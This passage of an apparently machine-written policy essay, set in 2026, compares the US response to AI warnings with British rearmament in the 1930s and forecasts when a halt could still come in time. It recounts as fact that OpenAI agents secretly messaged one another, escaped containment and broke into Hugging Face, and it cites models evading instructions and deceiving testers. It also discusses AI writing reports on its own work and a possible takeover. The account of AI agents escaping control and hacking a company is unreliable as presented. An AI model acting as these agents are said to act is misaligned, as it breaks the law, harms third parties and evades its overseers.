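| 5 July | Security staff investigate an outage that agents had caused, make repairs and let testing resume |
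| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

About eight weeks passed between late May and 19 July. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading AI experts and had the evidence on its own computers. But the people who handled the outage in July were not the ones who had noticed the agents' messages in May, and the leaders of the July response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. The recognition delay continued after the evidence arrived, much as it did when British officials received the Barcelona bombing data in 1939.

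OpenAI then quickly locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs and tightened its security. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. But much of what outsiders know still comes from the company. The research groups METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the incident, but Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes their investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

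The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. On 31 July a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published. In another letter, Rep. Casar's office asked for the agents' logs, public hearings and federal safeguards. OpenAI's reply on 31 August did not include the logs, and Casar called it insufficient. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal also demanded answers, and Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions.

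Congress was still mostly asking for information on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's announcement, when Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there had been, because companies might never report them.

The hearing also exposed a gap in the law. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but less than six weeks later, AI agents broke into computers without a person telling them to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent. He suggested strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would have to pay for the harm even if nobody had intended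 it or been careless.

### Bills that have not passed

The Anthropic researcher's resignation affected Congress faster than the break-in did. The researcher warned that people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that this had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention. Sources told her that a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was the only one with a chance before 2027. The senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan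 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Other proposals have come from both parties.

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, but override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune (September) | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
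| Sanders | Ban superintelligence |
| Kennedy | Require a "kill switch" |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Set up a regulator that evaluates advanced models, with government power to block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Do the same, and require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Do the same as the SAFE AI Act in less detail |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the Great American AI Act one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both the safety of the most advanced models and conflicting state laws. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan so far but harmful on balance, because it would override so many state laws. None of the last three proposals in the table would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a remarkable change in what is politically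 acceptable.

The proposals have therefore become stronger within six months. Any bill would still need the signature of a president who opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Unpassed bills also lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The White House has gone beyond its own order. Its Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration currently approves models. If so, companies already face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. But without a law, a president can drop such a policy as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

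Elsewhere, California and New York have passed binding laws on the safety of the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws predate the warnings of 2026, so they are better evidence of preparation than of reaction. Massachusetts has considered going further by requiring an independent evaluation every four months. Anthropic supports that proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

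Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has also asked Congress to require safety tests, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Large companies rarely ask for fines on themselves, though strict rules can suit a firm that already meets them. DuPont similarly backed limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell.

### Talks between the United States and China

Fear of China came up repeatedly at the September hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, because he thought a government that restricts the internet so severely was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

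The United States and China have begun to discuss the problem. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios's report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

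An incident channel could shorten the recognition delay if each side is willing to tell the other about its accidents. Chinese officials were slow to admit even to their own public that COVID-19 was spreading between people. Neither government has yet promised in writing to give up anything it wants to build, so the talks have not reached the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Ernst's prediction may therefore be wrong, but the plans and the essay, like the American bills, have no legal force.

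### Public pressure

*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the United States should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Such broad support is less decisive than it looks, because people can favour "guardrails" without considering what they would have to give up. Before Pearl Harbor, Americans gave Gallup completely different answers about sending troops than about selling aircraft. A better poll would ask whether people would accept slower medical research, or a Chinese lead in AI, in exchange for a halt. Politicians have noticed the public mood anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major issue in the November elections and that members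 of Congress were beginning to wake up, though he wondered whether they would "wake up fast enough".

Voters stopped some AI construction on 3 November. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes are poor evidence that people fear AI will escape control. The votes could still slow AI's growth a little, though companies can build in other towns.

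Campaigners worried about safety have written letters and gone to court. Public Citizen's open letter of 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), called the break-in a historic turning point. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary agreements would keep falling short. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asks the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

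Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own warnings. A court could bind the companies without waiting for Congress, but consumer law would be an unusual basis for halting a field of research.

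### Plans for an emergency

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and handle three AI emergencies: a system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In their first scenario, a company hands much of its AI research to a new model because it fears its competitors. Some employees see the danger but do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The model's evaluators suspect they could not tell if it were lying.

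Some of the ten measures that Wasil and colleagues recommended now have a rough equivalent.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Closest federal step by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Deadline for companies to hire their own external auditors |
| "Red lines" that activate an emergency plan | A classified threshold for hacking ability, with no emergency plan attached |
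| More hearings and briefings on AI threats | Senate hearing on rogue AI |
| Quick international communication in an emergency | Incident channel with China |

The classified threshold covers only one of the three dangers well. A model that excelled at designing pathogens or deceiving its testers could stay below it. Wasil and colleagues also wanted regular drills and written plans for particular scenarios, and the June order provides for neither.

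The US government has held some exercises, including one in June 2024 in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought officials and companies together for four hours to rehearse an AI security incident. The following January, the agency published a voluntary guide to sharing information about such incidents. More than two years after the exercise, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos was still asking senators to give utilities a clearer federal contact during attacks. He described a case in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system directed an attacker towards a water company's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the company had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

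### Comparing the delays with the 1930s

The response to warnings about AI so far most closely resembles Britain's early rearmament. British ministers recognised a danger from Germany, but they spent only a little money and tried not to disrupt ordinary trade. When American officials recognised that AI could hack, they asked companies to cooperate while trying not to weaken the country's lead in AI. In both cases, policy advanced after shocks and often slowed once they had passed.

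Whether the government's delay on AI looks similar to Britain's delay in rearming depends on the starting date. Britain took 37 months from Hitler's rise to power to approve Scheme F, its first serious rearmament programme. Almost 41 months have passed since Amodei's testimony without a federal law on advanced AI, but only eight months have passed since the restriction of Mythos.

The two records differ in other ways. Congress introduced conscription four months after Germany attacked France, and more than four months have now passed since the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is unfair to Congress, because the fall of a great power was a far larger shock than a break-in that killed nobody. American officials have proposed strong measures much sooner than British ministers did in the 1930s. But British rearmament grew year after year, while the United States abandoned its first rules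 for advanced AI and then restored part of them in a weaker form.

It is also harder to say when recognition has happened. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a sign that its models would pursue goals in ways nobody had intended. The White House had accepted by June that AI could be a dangerous hacking tool. Several senators now accept that it could also act against its developers' wishes, but Trump ordered the change of name to "Super Intelligence" the day before their hearing.

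## Where does the comparison fail for AI?

Comparing Congress with British ministers of the 1930s is an argument by analogy, and governments have made serious mistakes by relying on such arguments. Scholars have studied those mistakes and suggested ways to test a comparison before acting on it.

### How leaders choose analogies

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided in 1965 to send large forces to Vietnam. Many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared the conflict with the Korean War, in which the United States had saved South Korea from a communist invasion. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had a stable government and United Nations backing, and that its enemy had openly sent an army across the border, but his colleagues kept the comparison.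 Khong found that leaders often choose an analogy because of a surface resemblance to an event they remember well, and then interpret new evidence to fit it.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that officials write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are only presuming, then list how the past case and the present one are alike and how they differ. One of their examples is from 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of a new swine flu virus and officials, thinking of the 1918 pandemic, planned to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked what evidence would justify changing the plan, and Neustadt and May thought officials should ask this about every presumption.

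Officials were slow to accept experts' warnings about both the Second World War and the danger from AI, and in both cases a few large companies had the skills that governments needed. But there are more differences than similarities, and a comparison can also mislead because of how people chose the historical case.

### Which cases people remember

People remember the American, British and Soviet mobilisations because those countries won. Germany invaded ten countries between September 1939 and June 1941 and conquered nine of them. Few writers on AI mention Belgium, which had mobilised about 600,000 soldiers from a population of eight million and surrendered after 18 days of fighting.

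The table shows how much the success rate depends on the reference class. Success means escaping conquest in a war, dealing with a technological danger before it does its worst harm, and stopping a disease outbreak before it spreads worldwide.

| Reference class | Successes | Success rate | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% |
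| Those three and the nine countries Germany conquered | 3 of 12 | 25% | 29% |
| Atomic weapons, ozone loss, the year 2000 fault and climate change | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% |
| Those pandemics and SARS | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% |

The last column uses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for someone who starts with no view either way. After s successes in n cases, the chance of success in the next one is:

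(s + 1) / (n + 2)

These estimates are not forecasts for AI, because the cases are few and someone else would choose different ones. Small countries next to Germany could hardly have saved themselves by mobilising faster. The pandemics are biased towards failed responses, whereas the famous wars are biased towards successful ones. A pandemic is by definition an outbreak that nobody stopped, so a list of pandemics leaves out successes such as SARS, which health officials contained in 2003.

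By Laplace's rule, a single success raises the estimated chance of success next time only from 50% to 67%. Hatz, reviewing nuclear analogies, notes the same weakness in arguments from the history of the bomb, which happened only once and left a biased record. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ greatly. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help identify policies that are likely to fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. The war can do all of these things for AI, but it is much weaker evidence that people will act in time.

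People may also choose comparisons because they are comforting. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, points out that the current favourites have tolerable endings, because fascism lost and the nuclear arms race never led to a nuclear war. People speak of the Manhattan Project more readily than of Hiroshima. He accepts that a consoling story can rally allies, but thinks it makes people underestimate how new their situation is. This does not prove any comparison wrong, and some writers on AI choose grim ones, as Shulman did with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. But Tooze's point is a good reason to check whether someone who cites the war has also considered the countries that lost.

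### No agreed enemy

After Pearl Harbor, Americans knew who the enemy was, but after an AI disaster people might not agree on the cause. According to Hatz's review, several scholars see no agreement on AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

The best reply is that people have acted without an enemy, as they did against ozone loss and the year 2000 computer bug. At least one AI company has also slowed down without an attack. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Pressure on the industry may still have played a part. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes this pressure growing after several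 cases in which models seemed to evade human instructions.

Six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with rationing or conscription, which governments have rarely imposed without an enemy. The lack of an enemy therefore probably matters less for modest precautions than for the large sacrifices people associate with mobilisation.

### A danger that shapes the response

Germany hid some of its early rearmament and later exaggerated its strength, but German officers did not write the reports that British ministers read. An AI system might write the reports on its own work, or might advise against measures that would restrain it.

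The losing side in the Second World War does offer a precedent. Germany had mobilised an enormous army, but false information kept part of it in the wrong place. British intelligence caught German spies in Britain and used them to send false reports home. After the Normandy landings in June 1944, one double agent, Juan Pujol García, told the Germans that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany awarded him the Iron Cross and kept strong forces around Calais for weeks.

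Germany had few ways to check what its spies reported, whereas governments could check much of what an AI system tells them. Inspectors can count chips and measure a datacenter's electricity use without asking a model anything. Evaluators can also examine the companies from inside. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require companies to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already admitted some.

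Better human organisation might have let OpenAI catch its agents before the Hugging Face break-in, but it would help less against a more capable system that tried to hide. Inspectors would also need software to search the records of thousands of agents, and that software might itself be AI.

### Relying on what has to be restrained

AI companies increasingly need AI to do their research, whereas the United States did not need German factories to build its bombers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, switching AI off would remove that defence along with the danger.

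However, a halt on new models would leave existing ones in use. Anthropic's delay affects only a more powerful generation of models that it has not released, so its customers lose none of the models they already use.

This works only if the company stops before it relies on the dangerous system, which the fictional company in *AI 2027* fails to do with Agent-4. Dependence makes a late response harder, so it is mainly a reason to act early.

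### Rival states

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted one another but fought on the same side because Germany threatened them all. Their cooperation barely outlasted Germany's defeat. On AI, the United States most needs the cooperation of China, which is also the rival it fears most. Sears found the same problem behind other failures to act against shared dangers.

Amodei calls for a slowdown but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. These aims conflict, because China would have to trust the safety proposals of a country that was openly trying to keep it behind.

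Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) is a Chinese account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and the researcher Lisa Klaassen. They write that the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. Neither country is sure to win a long race, which gives both some reason to negotiate. The three writers suggest limits on models that could carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, though they expect such limits to be hard to supervise.

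Racing could also help the rival. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the finished model. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project supports this view. In Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from that spying that even very tight security would leave rival teams close behind. A country that expected to use a long lead for safety research would then have little time for it. By this argument, stopping development at home would also slow the rival, but only as far as the rival depends on stolen work.

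### An economy that has bet on AI

Tooze thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails chiefly because of who pays. He cites a colleague's remark that winding the project down would not have caused a stock market crash. In the *Financial Times*, he writes that the government ran the Manhattan Project and financed the research that followed, while AI grew out of private companies that made their money from search engines and advertising. These companies first paid for AI with their own cash, but the race has become so expensive that they now depend on Wall Street. The people who warn of disaster also profit from the technology, so when they ask for regulation, others suspect them of trying to protect their businesses.

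The contrast is less sharp after 1945. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed. But the government was their main customer and could cancel an order, as it did at Willow Run, whereas no single customer can stop AI by cancelling its orders.

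The financial stakes grew further in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the biggest share offering on record, according to Ortutay. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had been telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Any such figure assumes that AI will keep improving and spreading.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. This is some evidence against the idea that markets make any slowdown impossible, but investors may have expected the delay to produce a better product. They would probably react very differently to a halt of several years.

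Governments can also accept a market crash. American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, and governments imposed the pandemic restrictions anyway. They then spent heavily to keep firms and households solvent. Tooze is right that the money at stake makes halting AI harder than cancelling a weapons project would have been, but this is a political obstacle, and a frightened enough government could overcome it.

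When the US stopped civilian car production in 1942, car makers already had military contracts to replace their lost sales. A halt in AI training would not automatically bring AI companies a new customer. They could still sell access to existing models, which would keep many datacenters in use. Governments that wanted the companies' support could also pay them for safety research, as they once paid car makers for bombers.

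### Building and stopping

War production meant building things, while restraining AI may mostly mean stopping, which needs far less industrial conversion but much more agreement.

Suppose a government asks ten companies for help, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing what it is asked. If the task is to build bombers, the government can expect about 90% of them. One failed factory, like the shell plant at Mesquite, reduces the total without ruining the programme. If the task is to stop training a dangerous kind of model, one company that carries on may be enough to cause the disaster. The chance that all ten stop is:

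0.9¹⁰ = 35%

A halt to AI training also has to last. A bomber still exists after the workers who built it go home, but companies that stop training a model could start again whenever the government lost interest.

This calculation is too pessimistic if those who carry on are much weaker than those who stop. Someone training a model in secret would probably have few chips. Suppose the evader has 1% of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today, and better methods halve that need every eight months. The need must halve between six and seven times before the evader has enough, which gives a delay of:

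log₂(100) × 8 months ≈ 53 months

An imperfect halt could therefore gain more than four years. It would gain less if AI was speeding up the search for better methods, or if the evader stole a finished model. According to Hatz's review, the comparison between chips and uranium fails here. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy.

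Stopping one activity can also free people for another. The car ban released workers and metal for the war. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). This was industrial conversion on a tiny scale, and it was quick because the staff already knew how Anthropic's models worked.

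### While AI still needs people

People can still cut off an AI system's supplies, because it depends on them for chips, repairs and electricity.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate when AI will stop depending on humans. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could maintain themselves and grow in number even if every human died, which would require using robots to run mines, chip factories and power plants. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

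Lee bases his view on how slowly machines spread in the physical world. Around 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but six years later they were still uncommon. He thinks humanoid robots would need too many repairs, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies would profit by training AI on that knowledge. She thinks robots are held back more by poor software than by poor hardware, and software has improved much faster. She also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent system could invent small biological machines and so need few robots.

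If Lee is right, people would still be able to cut off a hostile AI system's supplies for decades to come. But they would have to know that it was hostile and agree to act. Lee thinks AI could direct a society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace its workers. He doubts that people would put up with this. Yet delivery drivers already follow instructions from an app because they are paid to, and a worker who repaired one power line would have no reason to suspect that the AI was hostile.

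AI's dependence on people also protects against only some disasters. Cotra thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity for its own purposes, because otherwise it would be destroying the people it depends on. But a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon would not need an AI that could survive without people.

### A fast and a slow scenario

Whether a response would come in time depends heavily on which forecast one believes. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think companies are not on track to make such systems trustworthy. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026)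 reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, warned that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, but also notes that many sceptics remain.

Earlier estimates were slower. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

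Past cases give a rough idea of how long a response takes. In the fastest American case, recognition took 8 months (from the outbreak of war in 1939 to the call for 50,000 aircraft) and the decision took 4 months (from that call to conscription). Halting car production took another 2 months, and the Willow Run plant took about 3 years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. The ozone treaty came 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic hole, a period that includes both recognition and decision.

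- **A national halt:** 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 months
- **A halt by treaty:** 28 + 2 = 30 months
- **A large building programme:** 8 + 4 + 36 = 48 months

The table compares these with the warning time, counted from July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Possible point of no return | Warning time | National halt | Treaty | Building programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
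| AI replaces human AI researchers, July 2027 | 12 months | 2 months late | 18 months late | 36 months late |
| AI outperforms top experts, end of 2027 | 17 months | In time | 13 months late | 31 months late |
| Superintelligence, mid-2029 | 35 months | In time | In time | 13 months late |
| Self-sufficient AI, 2036 (Cotra) | about 10 years | In time | In time | In time |
| Self-sufficient AI, 2076 (Lee) | about 50 years | In time | In time | In time |

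The July 2027 date comes from one of several simple projections by Lifland and colleagues, and the others range from February 2027 to mid-2028. In the fast scenario, only a national halt has a chance, and it would protect the country only if no other country went on to build the same thing. In the slow scenario, there is time for almost any response, even with many mistakes. But if recognition took as long as it did in the United States, counting from January 1933, a building programme would take 127 months and narrowly miss Cotra's date.

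The rows do not all describe the same event. Someone could expect AI researchers to lose their jobs in 2027 and still expect robots to need human help until 2076. On that view, people might no longer understand or control the most capable systems after 2027, but they could still cut off their supplies until 2076. A response between those dates might still work, but it would mean confronting systems that could plan against it.

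AI forecasts can change quickly. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their expectations had hardly changed. Twelve weeks later they moved their forecasts much earlier. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given AI only even odds of replacing human researchers before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of the speed-up at a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. New evidence could make the forecasts later again. A government that plans around one date could therefore be badly wrong in either direction, as Britain was when it assumed each day that no major war would come for ten years.

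Governments and companies can also change the warning time, which the democracies of the 1930s could do only to a limited extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the purpose of a slowdown is to lengthen this time so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If every leading developer had halved its pace from early December 2026, the warning time in the first row would have grown from 12 months to about 20, enough for a national halt. Cutting the pace to a quarter would have given about 34 months, enough for a treaty.

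Anthropic's six weeks fall far short of that and apply to only one company. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei first proposed a slower pace, but Karpf objects to letting companies that are competing for customers and investors set the pace. Amodei now wants a law that limits the pace of development and requires testing, though getting it through Congress would use up some of the time it is meant to gain.
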